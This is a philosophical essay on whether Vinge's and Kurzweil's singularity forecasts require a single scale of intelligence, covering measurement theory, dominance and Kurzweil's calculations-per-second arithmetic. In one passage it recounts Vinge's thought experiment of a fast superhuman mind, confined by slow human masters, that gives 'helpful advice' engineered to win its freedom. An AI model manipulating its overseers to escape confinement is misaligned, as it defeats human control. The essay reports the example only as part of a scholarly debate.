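# Does the Singularity Thesis of Vinge and Kurzweil Need a Single Scale of Intelligence?

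## What the objection says and what a scale of intelligence would have to be

The technological singularity is a break in human history that some authors expect to follow the creation of intelligence greater than human. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the forecast widely known in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later put the date at 2045 in his own books. The argument is that computers are growing steadily more capable, and that once they match people at designing computers, they will build systems that surpass people, which will then build even better ones. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) describes the outcome as a sharp turn after which the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) traces the word "singularity" to a remark by the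 mathematician John von Neumann, published in 1958.

"Greater", "surpass" and "better" are all comparisons, and a comparison supposes some way of ranking things. Critics of the forecast doubt that there is a single scale of intelligence, meaning a ranking of all minds in which, for any two, either one is higher or they are level. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but can do almost nothing else. If there is no fact about whether the calculator or the person is more intelligent overall, then "more intelligent than a human" may not mark a point that machines could one day pass.

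### Three forecasts under one name

The denial weakens some forecasts more than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and a party to the debate, sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

He called one school Accelerating Change and named Kurzweil among its advocates. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so people who expect as much change in the future as they have already seen will expect too little. In the strong version, change follows smooth and usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict with fair precision when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

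Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that the future after a superhuman mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable. The school argues that one would have to be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do, just as one must play chess at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

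The Intelligence Explosion, which Yudkowsky credits to the statistician I. J. Good and to himself, starts from the premise that intelligence is the source of technology. Technology that raises intelligence therefore creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process produces minds "orders of magnitude more powerful than human" before physical limits stop it.

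Yudkowsky drew these distinctions to show that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, makes a prediction that the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. They also assume slower progress than an intelligence explosion would produce.

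Eden, who is more conciliatory, holds that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human. But his own list shows that the accounts differ in what accelerates. For Good it is intelligence, for Kurzweil it is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, and for the economist Robin Hanson it is economic growth. Calculations and economic output have units whatever intelligence turns out to be, so an argument against scales of intelligence could refute one of these forecasts without affecting another. Superintelligence is harder to separate from the question of a scale. Eden thinks that it underlies every version, and also that IQ scores would become meaningless for minds so far above ours. The most familiar measure of intelligence would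 then not apply to the minds the forecast is about, and Eden lists a metric for the intelligence of AI systems among the open questions.

### Müller's version of the objection

Müller states the objection in one sentence. He says that Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), seem to treat intelligence as "one-dimensional" and to assume that the set of all intelligent agents is "well-ordered" in the mathematical sense, though they say little in their books about what intelligence is. He words the objection cautiously and does not develop it.

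"Well-ordered" is a stronger condition than the forecast could need. In mathematics, a set is well-ordered when any two of its members stand in a definite order and every non-empty selection of members has a least one. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are well-ordered, but the fractions greater than zero are not, because there is always a smaller fraction. In a well-ordered set, every member except the greatest, if there is one, also has an immediate successor. Applied to all possible minds, this would mean that there is a least intelligent mind, and that each mind has a next more intelligent one with none in between. No version of the singularity depends on that, because machines could improve by arbitrarily small steps.

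A total order is enough for ranking. Any two members must be comparable, and if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X must be above Z. Strictly, even a total order is slightly too strong, because it does not let two different minds tie, and a scale of intelligence should. Müller used the better term, "totally-ordered", in an otherwise identical sentence of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the same year. His 2026 revision of the entry drops the sentence from its section on superintelligence but keeps a different complaint, about the "obvious weaknesses" of equating intelligence with processing power.

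This repair leaves two gaps in the objection. First, "one-dimensional" and "totally ordered" are different properties. A school can rank its pupils by average mark even if they sat examinations in ten unrelated subjects, so the fact that intelligence has many sides does not yet show that no single ranking exists. Second, and more important for Kurzweil and Vinge, an author may believe in a single scale without using it in his argument. Even if Kurzweil assumed such a scale, we would need to know what his forecast requires it to do before we could tell whether the forecast fails without it.

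### Rank, gaps and a true zero

The usual vocabulary for describing scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946). Stevens defines measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and different rules give the numerals different amounts of meaning. We can tell how much the numerals mean by checking which changes to them preserve everything that matters in the measurement.

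An ordinal scale gives only rank, so any renumbering that preserves the order is as good as the original. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. A mineral of hardness 3 is softer than one of hardness 6, but the numbers could just as well have been 10 and 11.

On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, the gaps between values have meaning too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But the zero is a convention. To convert between such scales, we use a rule of the form x′ = ax + b, and adding the constant b changes the ratios between values, so 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Only a ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero. We can change its units only by multiplying by a constant, as from feet to inches, so "twice as long" stays true in any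 unit.

Stevens wrote that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and that they have no need to define zero intelligence. If he is right, "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on any test in common use, and neither does a claim that machine intelligence doubles every so many years. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his typology to decide which statistical methods an analyst may apply. This section uses it only to check whether a statement stays true when the units change.

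### Comparing minds with several abilities

All this assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be placed on a scale. Intelligence looks more like health, the main example in D'Ambrosio and Hedden's *Multidimensional Adjectives*. If one person has a strong heart and bad joints, and another has a weak heart and good joints, which of them is healthier depends on how much weight each trait gets, and the word "healthier" does not by itself fix those weights.

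The same thing happens with minds. Suppose we score calculation, memory and social judgement out of ten each. A human scores 5 on all three. System A is brilliant at calculation and memory but poor at social judgement, while system B is good at all three. A composite score is a weighted average of the three scores, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1.

| | Calculation | Memory | Social judgement | Composite, equal weights | Composite, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
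|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| System A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| System B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

System A beats the human on equal weights but loses when social judgement carries enough of the weight. If w is the weight on social judgement, A's composite score is 9 − 7w, which exceeds the human's 5 only when w is below 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone who says that A has surpassed human intelligence is therefore assuming that w is below 4/7, probably without noticing.

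System B is better than the human at every ability, so it ranks higher under any choice of weights. This relation is called dominance, which means being at least as good in every ability compared and better in at least one. Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Neither A nor the human dominates the other, and the same is true of A and B (A overtakes B once w drops below 2/7).

Dominance can also be judged from much weaker measurements than a composite score needs. Suppose the scores for social judgement are only ordinal, so that squaring them loses no information because it keeps their order. The human now has 25, A has 4 and B has 49. B still dominates the human, because dominance depends only on order. But on equal weights A now scores 7.3 against the human's 11.7, where before it led by 6.7 to 5, even though neither mind has changed. A composite score therefore depends on the size of the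 gaps within each ability and on an exchange rate between a point of memory and a point of social judgement, and ranks provide neither.

A theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow applies to procedures that merge the ranks directly, without weights, if we treat abilities as voters and minds as candidates. Such a procedure should work for any combination of rankings, put X above Y whenever every ability does, let no single ability determine the result, and compare two minds only by how they rank against each other on each ability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, no procedure meets all these conditions except in the simplest cases. Another problem is that some abilities are measured only by ranks and others by true quantities, such as the number of items recalled. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* uses a theorem by Anna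 Khmelnitskaya to show that plausible-looking rules for combining different types of scale are inconsistent with one another.

Philosophers disagree about how to compare a pair like A and the human. On one view the ranking is incomplete, so neither is at least as intelligent as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards another view, on which one is at least as intelligent as the other but it is indeterminate which, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. A defender of the singularity might welcome this view because it preserves the idea that any two minds stand in some order. But a prediction that machines will pass the human level is of no use if it is indeterminate whether machines like A have passed it. There is no dispute about B, because it ranks the same way against the human on every weighting.

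The weakness of dominance is that it depends on which abilities are on the list. If we add an ability at which the human scores 5 and B scores 1, B no longer dominates. The longer and more varied the list, the harder it is for any system to be ahead on all of it, and a critic can always propose another ability. Anyone who forecasts dominance therefore has to name the list and justify stopping there. That is difficult, though less so than defending a set of weights, and the justification can be practical. For instance, the abilities that matter for designing computers may form a fairly short list.

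### The weakest measurement that will do

Stevens ended his paper by asking how one can transform a scale's values and still have the scale serve its purpose. We can ask the same question of sentences about machine intelligence.

| Form of the claim | Weakest measurement under which it makes sense |
|---|---|
| The system is at least as good as people at everything on a stated list, and better at something | Rank on each ability separately; no single scale |
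| The system is more intelligent than people, though worse at some things | A single ordinal scale |
| This improvement in intelligence was as large as the last one | A single interval scale |
| The system is a thousand times as intelligent as a person | A single ratio scale |

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's strong claim for the intelligence explosion belongs low in this table. Improvements "of similar magnitude" require an interval scale, and minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human require a ratio scale, if "powerful" refers to intelligence. His core claim refers only to minds smarter than the smartest existing humans, and a system like B could meet that description by dominance alone. The two claims belong to the same school and often appear together, but an objection that defeats one may not apply to the other. It therefore helps to identify the weakest kind of measurement under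 which each claim still makes sense, whether the claim comes from Vinge's essay, Kurzweil's date or a test score offered as evidence.

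## Vinge's 1993 essay and the claim that superhuman minds differ in kind

Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote the paper for a March 1993 symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. He neither defined intelligence nor proposed a way to measure it, so his essay is a good test of how much an author can argue using only the comparison "greater than human".

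Five years later Robin Hanson organised a debate about the idea. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and the argument then continued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Vinge's replies often explain what he meant more clearly than the essay does.

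### Four routes and a date

Vinge names four ways greater-than-human intelligence could arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge is more confident because there are several routes and any one would be enough.

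The routes call for different kinds of comparison. Someone who links a person to a computer, or improves a person's brain, starts from a human being and adds something. If the person loses no ability in the process, the enhanced person dominates the original one, and nobody has to weigh abilities against each other. A computer that engineers build from scratch might not dominate a human being. It could turn out as lopsided as the imaginary system A, and then whether it had passed the human level would depend on the choice of weights.

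Vinge thinks that amplifying human intelligence is probably the easier route to superhuman intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He remarks that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence". If so, a person with a computer could already reach the top of the most familiar scale of intelligence, yet Vinge did not think that the singularity had arrived. He therefore cannot simply mean a higher score on such tests when he writes "greater than human". The tests also cannot distinguish between minds that answer every question correctly, because all of them get the same score.

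Vinge based his predicted date on the progress of computer hardware. Three of the routes depend heavily on better computers (in a later note he added that the biological route does too, indirectly), and computers had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He still calls that range reasonable in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with notes he wrote in 2003.

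Experts disagreed about how far hardware was from matching the human brain. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and Vinge reports three opinions from it. One minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, a factor of 1,000. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, so the gap might be as large as ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion. To convert these gaps into dates, suppose that computing power doubles every eighteen months. The majority estimated only years, so the gap in its row is calculated from the same doubling time.

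| Opinion at the 1992 workshop | Gap in computing power | Doublings needed | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minority | Up to 1,000 times | Up to 10 | By 2007 |
| Majority | About 100 to 100 million times | 7 to 27 | 2002 to 2032 |
| Second minority | Up to 10 billion times | Up to 33 | As late as 2042 |

Vinge's window lies just inside the majority's range. If the largest gap was real, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work. He thought the singularity might then never come, rather than merely be delayed.

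All these figures are ratios of computing power, which are meaningful because computing power has a true zero, but they are not ratios of intelligence. In Vinge's view, a human-equivalent mind will generally require hardware as powerful as a brain, and he expects the software to take longer, with many false starts. He mentions one "far-fetched" exception, in which developers build a human-equivalent mind on weaker hardware and accept that it will be slow. In that case the hardware determines how fast the mind thinks, while the kind of mind depends on its design.

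In his 2003 notes, Vinge says the essay missed the strongest objection, that engineers with enough raw computing power might still fail to organise it into anything superhuman. He offers a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to software effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware would yield only steady growth in what computers can do.

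Unlike the hardware trend, this law requires a measure of ability on which the size of a gap is meaningful. If we could only rank software systems, we could not distinguish this law from one on which software improves as fast as hardware, because the systems would rank in the same order under both. Vinge recognized this difficulty in his 1998 replies, where he called the law "a bungle" as stated because he had given no hint of what a quantity of software effectiveness would be.

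### Faster progress and the end of old models

Vinge expects progress to become much faster once greater-than-human minds drive it. He sees no reason why those minds would not create still more intelligent ones in even less time, and he supports this by quoting I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. His own argument is an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Humans can ask "what if?" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks computers that run such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

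"Thousands of times faster" compares the times two processes take to solve the same problem, so it needs no scale of intelligence. But speed alone may not give Vinge the acceleration he wants. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took him to be claiming that progress speeds up with the processors involved, and raised two problems. For most of the last hundred thousand years, progress accelerated greatly although human brains ran no faster. Over the twentieth century, computers became far faster, but progress, at least as economists measure it, did not speed up much. Hanson added that most people would accept superhuman machines and an unimaginable world if these had a billion years to arrive, but that Vinge was promising much the same within decades and had given no analysis to support this.

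A defender of Vinge can use the first of Hanson's problems to support him. If progress accelerated while brains stayed the same, something other than speed of thought was responsible, perhaps language, writing or larger populations, and a better-designed mind might supply more of it. But this defense relies on the quality of thought instead of its speed, and Vinge could quantify only the speed.

For Vinge, the singularity is the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In 1998 he explained that he had taken the word from mathematics and general relativity, where it marks the place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. The essay says that science fiction writers met the problem early, when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully and ran into "an opaque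 wall across the future". Vinge considers superhumanity the essence of the singularity. Rapid change without it would not produce such a wall, only a glut of new technology that people never properly absorbed.

### The dog mind

Vinge divides superhuman minds into two types while arguing against Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology who thought that people could safely confine them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters, and over the years the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge calls a mind that is equivalent to a human's but faster "weakly superhuman".

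Vinge describes strong superhumanity as "more than cranking up the clock speed". He admits that he finds it hard to say precisely what else it involves, so he gives an example. He imagines a dog's mind running many times faster than normal and asks, plainly expecting the answer no, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

If that is the right answer, a mind's level of intelligence cannot be its quality multiplied by its speed. Suppose a dog's mind had quality 1 and a human's had quality 100. On that scale, a dog whose mind ran at 101 times its normal speed would be more intelligent than a human whose mind ran at normal speed. Raising the human's quality to a million would not help, because a fast enough dog would still score higher. The same is true of any scale on which speed can make up for quality without limit.

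A single ranking of minds is still possible. Olympic medal tables usually rank countries by gold medals and use silvers only to break ties. No number of silvers makes up for a missing gold, but the table still puts any two countries in order. We could likewise rank minds first by kind and then by speed. Or speed might raise a mind's level only up to a ceiling set by its design, and the dog's ceiling might be below the human level. Vinge's example is compatible with either possibility. It counts against the idea that extra speed can make up for a lack of insight, but an ordinal scale doesn't require that.

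Vinge's dog example is weaker as an argument that speed matters little for minds like ours. People, unlike dogs, write down what they learn and study their own brains, so a thousand years of human thought can accumulate in a way that a thousand years of a dog's cannot. Vinge himself adds that the outcome might be different if the dog mind were "cleverly rewired" before someone sped it up. A fast human-equivalent mind might do its own rewiring and so become strongly superhuman. The philosopher Max More, commenting in 1998, doubted that this would be quick or easy, because people already have human-level intelligence and their cognitive scientists have not yet raised it.

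Towards the end of the essay, Vinge describes some features of strong superhumanity. Such minds could communicate at varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. These are differences in how a mind is built, and none of them makes it greater or lesser than ours. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, Vinge compares the minds of the future to bacteria, which pass genes across an immense range of types, and to business corporations, which grow and shrink and acquire the knowledge of their failed competitors. Both are very unlike a human self. But nobody would infer from the exchange of genes that bacteria are more intelligent than dogs, and if strongly superhuman minds are greater than ours, it must be for some further reason.

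### Passages that rank minds

Elsewhere Vinge freely ranks minds as higher or lower. Rabbits, robins and chimpanzees do not have people as their tools, he points out, and he expects people to have no more command over an ultraintelligent machine. He also paraphrases a rule he remembers from Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us.

The animal comparisons put humans above each of the animals but leave open whether a rabbit is above a robin, which Vinge does not need to settle. Humans also do not have to be better at everything. European robins can take their direction from the Earth's magnetic field, which people cannot do without a compass. A shorter list of abilities, such as planning, making instruments and passing on knowledge, keeps humans from being the tools of other animals. Humans are better than robins at everything on that list, so a scale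 that covers all minds would add nothing to the comparison.

While discussing machines with built-in rules of conduct, Vinge imagines "a willing slave, who has 1000 times your capabilities in every way". Read literally, this requires a ratio scale for every capability, so that one mind could have a thousand times another's tact. But Vinge uses the number only once, to say that the slave could satisfy all your safe wishes and still have 99.9% of its time free. That calculation works if the slave is a thousand times faster than you, so that it does a full day's work in under a minute and a half. The number therefore measures speed, and speed alone gives only weak superhumanity. The words "in every way" add that the slave surpasses you in each ability.

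The forecast also doesn't depend on the number. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) leaves out the slave and the factor of a thousand but makes the same forecast.

### Three meanings of a difference in kind

By 1998 Vinge had reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". "Qualitatively" could mean several things here, and these meanings differ in what they require of a measure of intelligence.

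The claim that superhuman minds differ in kind could mean that they lie off any scale that includes us, much as a ranking of swimmers has no place for a violinist. Vinge cannot accept this reading, because it would make "greater than human" meaningless. Some unpredictability would remain, since he grants in his replies that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. But a mind that is merely strange need not be good at technology, so its arrival would give no reason to expect faster progress. A defender could answer that the strange mind is better than ours at everything technology requires, even though the two are incomparable overall. That answer is sound, but it still ranks the two minds on the abilities that technology requires.

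A difference in kind could also come from crossing a threshold on a scale. Water warms degree by degree and then boils, although the last degree is no larger than the others. This reading fits Vinge's comparisons with animals, and it requires only that some minds fall below the threshold and others above it. Hanson suggested that our ancestors crossed one such threshold when they acquired general language, and he compared this to the distinction between general and narrow systems in the theory of computation.

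The parallel can be used against Vinge. A computer is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People with pencil and paper can do this too. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) quotes another participant, Damien Sullivan, who thought it incoherent to expect a superhuman mind built out of computation to do something beyond Turing-completeness. If Sullivan is right, people crossed the last threshold of this sort long ago, and superhuman machines will differ from us only in speed and size.

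Much depends on the phrase "given enough time". A person carrying out one step per second would need almost 32 years to follow what a computer running at a billion steps per second does in one second, and might finish without understanding what the calculation was for. Hanson concedes that people are slow and have limited, unreliable memories, but he relies on large numbers of them working for long enough. Leitl (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, another message from that summer's debate, replied that insects perceive and represent vastly more than viroids (infectious strands of bare RNA) do. He thought it presumptuous to suppose that similar increases could not go beyond the human level. His argument makes a further threshold conceivable, but it gives no evidence that one exists or where it would be.

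Read most literally, Vinge's phrase "less understandable" means that people will be unable to follow what happens. This describes the observers and involves no scale of minds. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, but they do not conclude that the weather is more intelligent than they are. Two strangers without a common language may fail to understand each other, but they cannot each be more intelligent than the other. Vinge therefore cannot infer that a mind is superior from our failure to understand it.

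The opposite inference is also unsafe. A beginner cannot predict a strong chess program's moves but can predict from its rank alone that it will win. The strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge's school does not account for such predictions.

### How much could people understand?

In earlier conversations, Vinge had mostly met people who doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's. The 1998 commentators more often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

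Hal Finney, a cryptographer, examined the popular comparison of humans facing superhuman minds to insects facing humans. He argued that insects probably understand nothing but have an inborn model of the world that guides their behaviour, so we should ask whether that model works when they deal with us. Butterflies avoid large animals, which serves them well with humans, since some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived beside people for a very long time. Finney concluded that we may be able to predict some simple things about superhuman minds without appreciating the full power of their thought. Kessell-Haak (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, proposed the chimpanzee as a better comparison, since chimpanzees have fairly complex social lives and a simple sense of self.

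Finney's case refutes the claim that we could predict nothing, but it offers limited reassurance because an insect's inborn rules work only while people keep behaving as they did before. A cockroach, for example, has no inherited rule for a new insecticide. This is close to what Vinge meant by models that we must discard. Still, Finney usefully changed the question to which particular predictions succeed, which we can answer case by case without deciding how far one mind stands above another.

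The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for limits that apply to every mind. If relativity is right, no machine can send a signal faster than light, however clever it is, so we can exclude some futures without knowing anything about the minds that live in them. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity every goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success, but he conceded that Nielsen's examples were evidence against this.

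Hanson's own comment came closest to the objection about scales. He asked whether creatures really fall into a linear ranking in which none can understand another much more intelligent than itself. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, a handicap people don't have. He said the sciences of mind already give us the concepts to describe a "zoo of possible minds", each with advantages and disadvantages. Hanson expected our predictions to fade gradually into a fog of possibilities, without an abrupt limit.

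Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition, and instead made the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable. Hanson found it hard to object to that. Vinge also described a creature he found increasingly plausible. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would draw on extraordinarily good "intuition" from a vast number of unconscious processes, and the whole would be more creative and competent than any person. We could not assign such a creature a single level by looking at the part that makes its decisions, and would have to compare what the whole creature can do with what people can do.

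Kurzweil also rejects the wall. In the 1980s he found it difficult to see past the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans, but he changed his mind after thinking about it for some twenty years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he writes that although our brains are limited to about a hundred trillion connections, we have enough power of abstraction to make "meaningful statements" about life after the singularity. He predicts, for instance, that most experience will move into virtual reality and that the new intelligence will continue to represent human civilisation. He also expects people to merge with their technology, so that they become more intelligent along with what they observe.

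Kurzweil has not shown that his predictions are reliable, since a meaningful statement can still be false. He could accept Vinge's milder claim without giving up any of them. The two men differ more sharply over numbers. Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a thousand times more intelligent than today's and work a thousand times faster. Like Vinge, he distinguishes intelligence from speed, but he puts a figure on both. His claim that a year would then be like a millennium depends only on the figure for speed.

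### A comparison without a quantity

If Müller is right that no single scale ranks all minds, his objection would not affect Vinge's hardware trend, which concerns computation, or his point that simulations can work faster than natural selection. Nor would it affect Vinge's milder claim about the future, which concerns what people can understand. But Vinge still needs the comparison in "greater than human", and a similar comparison whenever one generation of minds creates the next.

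Dominance can provide both. A mind that dominates people on the abilities that technological progress requires is greater than human in the sense that matters to his argument. If its successor dominates it on the same abilities, the successor also dominates people. This doesn't require measuring how much greater either mind is, or ranking either one against a dog, a bacterium or a very different type of mind.

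Dominance makes Vinge's predicted date hard to check. He said that he would be surprised if "this event" happened before 2005 or after 2030, and we can check that only if there is an event to date. On a single ordinal scale, the event would be the moment the best machine passed the human level. With dominance, machines overtake people at one ability after another, and the process is complete only when they have passed us at every ability on the list. Suppose they pass us at arithmetic in the 1950s, at chess in 1997, at designing computers in 2028 and at running a laboratory in 2035. Vinge is right if computer design completes the list but wrong if laboratory work belongs on it too, so he would have to name the abilities before anyone could check his prediction.

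## Kurzweil's 2045 date and the count of calculations per second

Vinge gave his readers no way to tell when "this event" would have happened, but Kurzweil ties the singularity to a measure of computing capacity, calculations per second (cps). He expects it in 2045 because he expects the world's computers to reach a certain capacity in about that year. Most of his forecast therefore concerns a quantity that engineers can measure and that has a true zero. The problem arises when he turns the count into a statement about intelligence.

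### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks that computing follows what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He applies this law to every evolutionary process, and he counts technology as one. Each stage of such a process produces more capable methods, which help to create the next stage, so the process speeds up. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, which speeds up its progress further.

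Any single method of making computers faster eventually stops producing large gains. Chip makers who shrink transistors improve their chips slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all, so their progress follows an S-shaped curve. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but he also expected a new method to replace shrinking transistors, as he thinks had happened four times since the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. It had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

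He supports this curve with a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He makes two assumptions about them:

V = C₁ × W

W = C₂ × (the sum of V over all time so far)

In the first equation, computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W). In the second, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Together, the equations imply that W grows at the rate C₁C₂W. Because this rate is proportional to W itself, W grows exponentially, and both W and V double at regular intervals.

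To explain why the intervals have shortened, Kurzweil adds that spending on computers, N, grows exponentially too, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N × V. The growth rate of W is then C₁C₂N, which itself grows exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. (His printed solution contains a slip, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but his equations do yield a double exponential.)

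V is computing power per dollar and W is knowledge of a single subject, so neither is intelligence. The model has no variable for the engineers' own intelligence, and it would work the same way if they were no cleverer in 2045 than in 1900.

The first assumption makes W the same quantity as V in different units, so W needs no separate measurement. Kurzweil calls that assumption conservative, because innovations usually multiply computing power instead of adding to it. If we counted knowledge in innovations, each one would add 1 to W and multiply V by a fixed factor. Under the second assumption, computing power would then become infinite at a finite date, which Kurzweil says will not happen. The shape of the curve thus depends on how we count knowledge, and his real evidence is the record of the 49 machines.

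He also claims that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can get this figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000.

Either total requires a unit of progress and some way to add up progress in different technologies, much as a composite score requires weights for different abilities. The economist John Quiggin doubted that the acceleration extended beyond computing. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he noted that his copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. Someone who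 gives transport more weight than computing will find much less acceleration. But the calculation behind the 2045 date does not use this broader measure.

### From neurons to the year 2045

The calculation begins with the brain. In 2001 Kurzweil assumed that a brain has 100 billion neurons (10¹¹, or 1 followed by eleven zeros), that each neuron has on average 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second:

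10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

For a population of ten billion, the total is 2 × 10²⁶ cps. He then fitted a formula to his data on computers, in which t is the number of centuries since 1900:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^t − 11)

According to Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one human brain in about 2023 and that of the whole human race in about 2049. From 2000 onwards, the formula counts the simple calculations that neural networks perform, which Kurzweil took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations.

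Four years later, Kurzweil combined the price of computing with the amount people spend on it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from his 2005 book, in which he rounds his estimate of the brain's computing power down to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Spending $1 trillion a year buys a billion times as much computing power as spending $1,000.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
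|---|---|---|
| Computing power that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New computing power each year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| All living human brains | 10²⁶ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| New computing power as a multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects a single year's new computers to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. He expects a year's new computers to match those brains by the early 2030s, but he thinks this would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough.

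### From calculations to intelligence

Every number in the table is an amount of computing power, an amount of money or a ratio of two such amounts. But Kurzweil (2005) writes in *A singularity q + a* that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". Taken literally, this is a ratio of intelligence, so it needs a ratio scale. The calculation provides one only if we assume that a computer with a billion times the cps of all human brains has a billion times their intelligence.

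This assumption is easy to miss because "powerful" can describe both computers and minds. In the book's epilogue, Kurzweil imagines a one-kilogram computer that runs at 10⁴² cps and calls it 10¹⁶ times more powerful than all biological human brains. If "powerful" refers to calculations per second, the arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't yet show how well the computer thinks.

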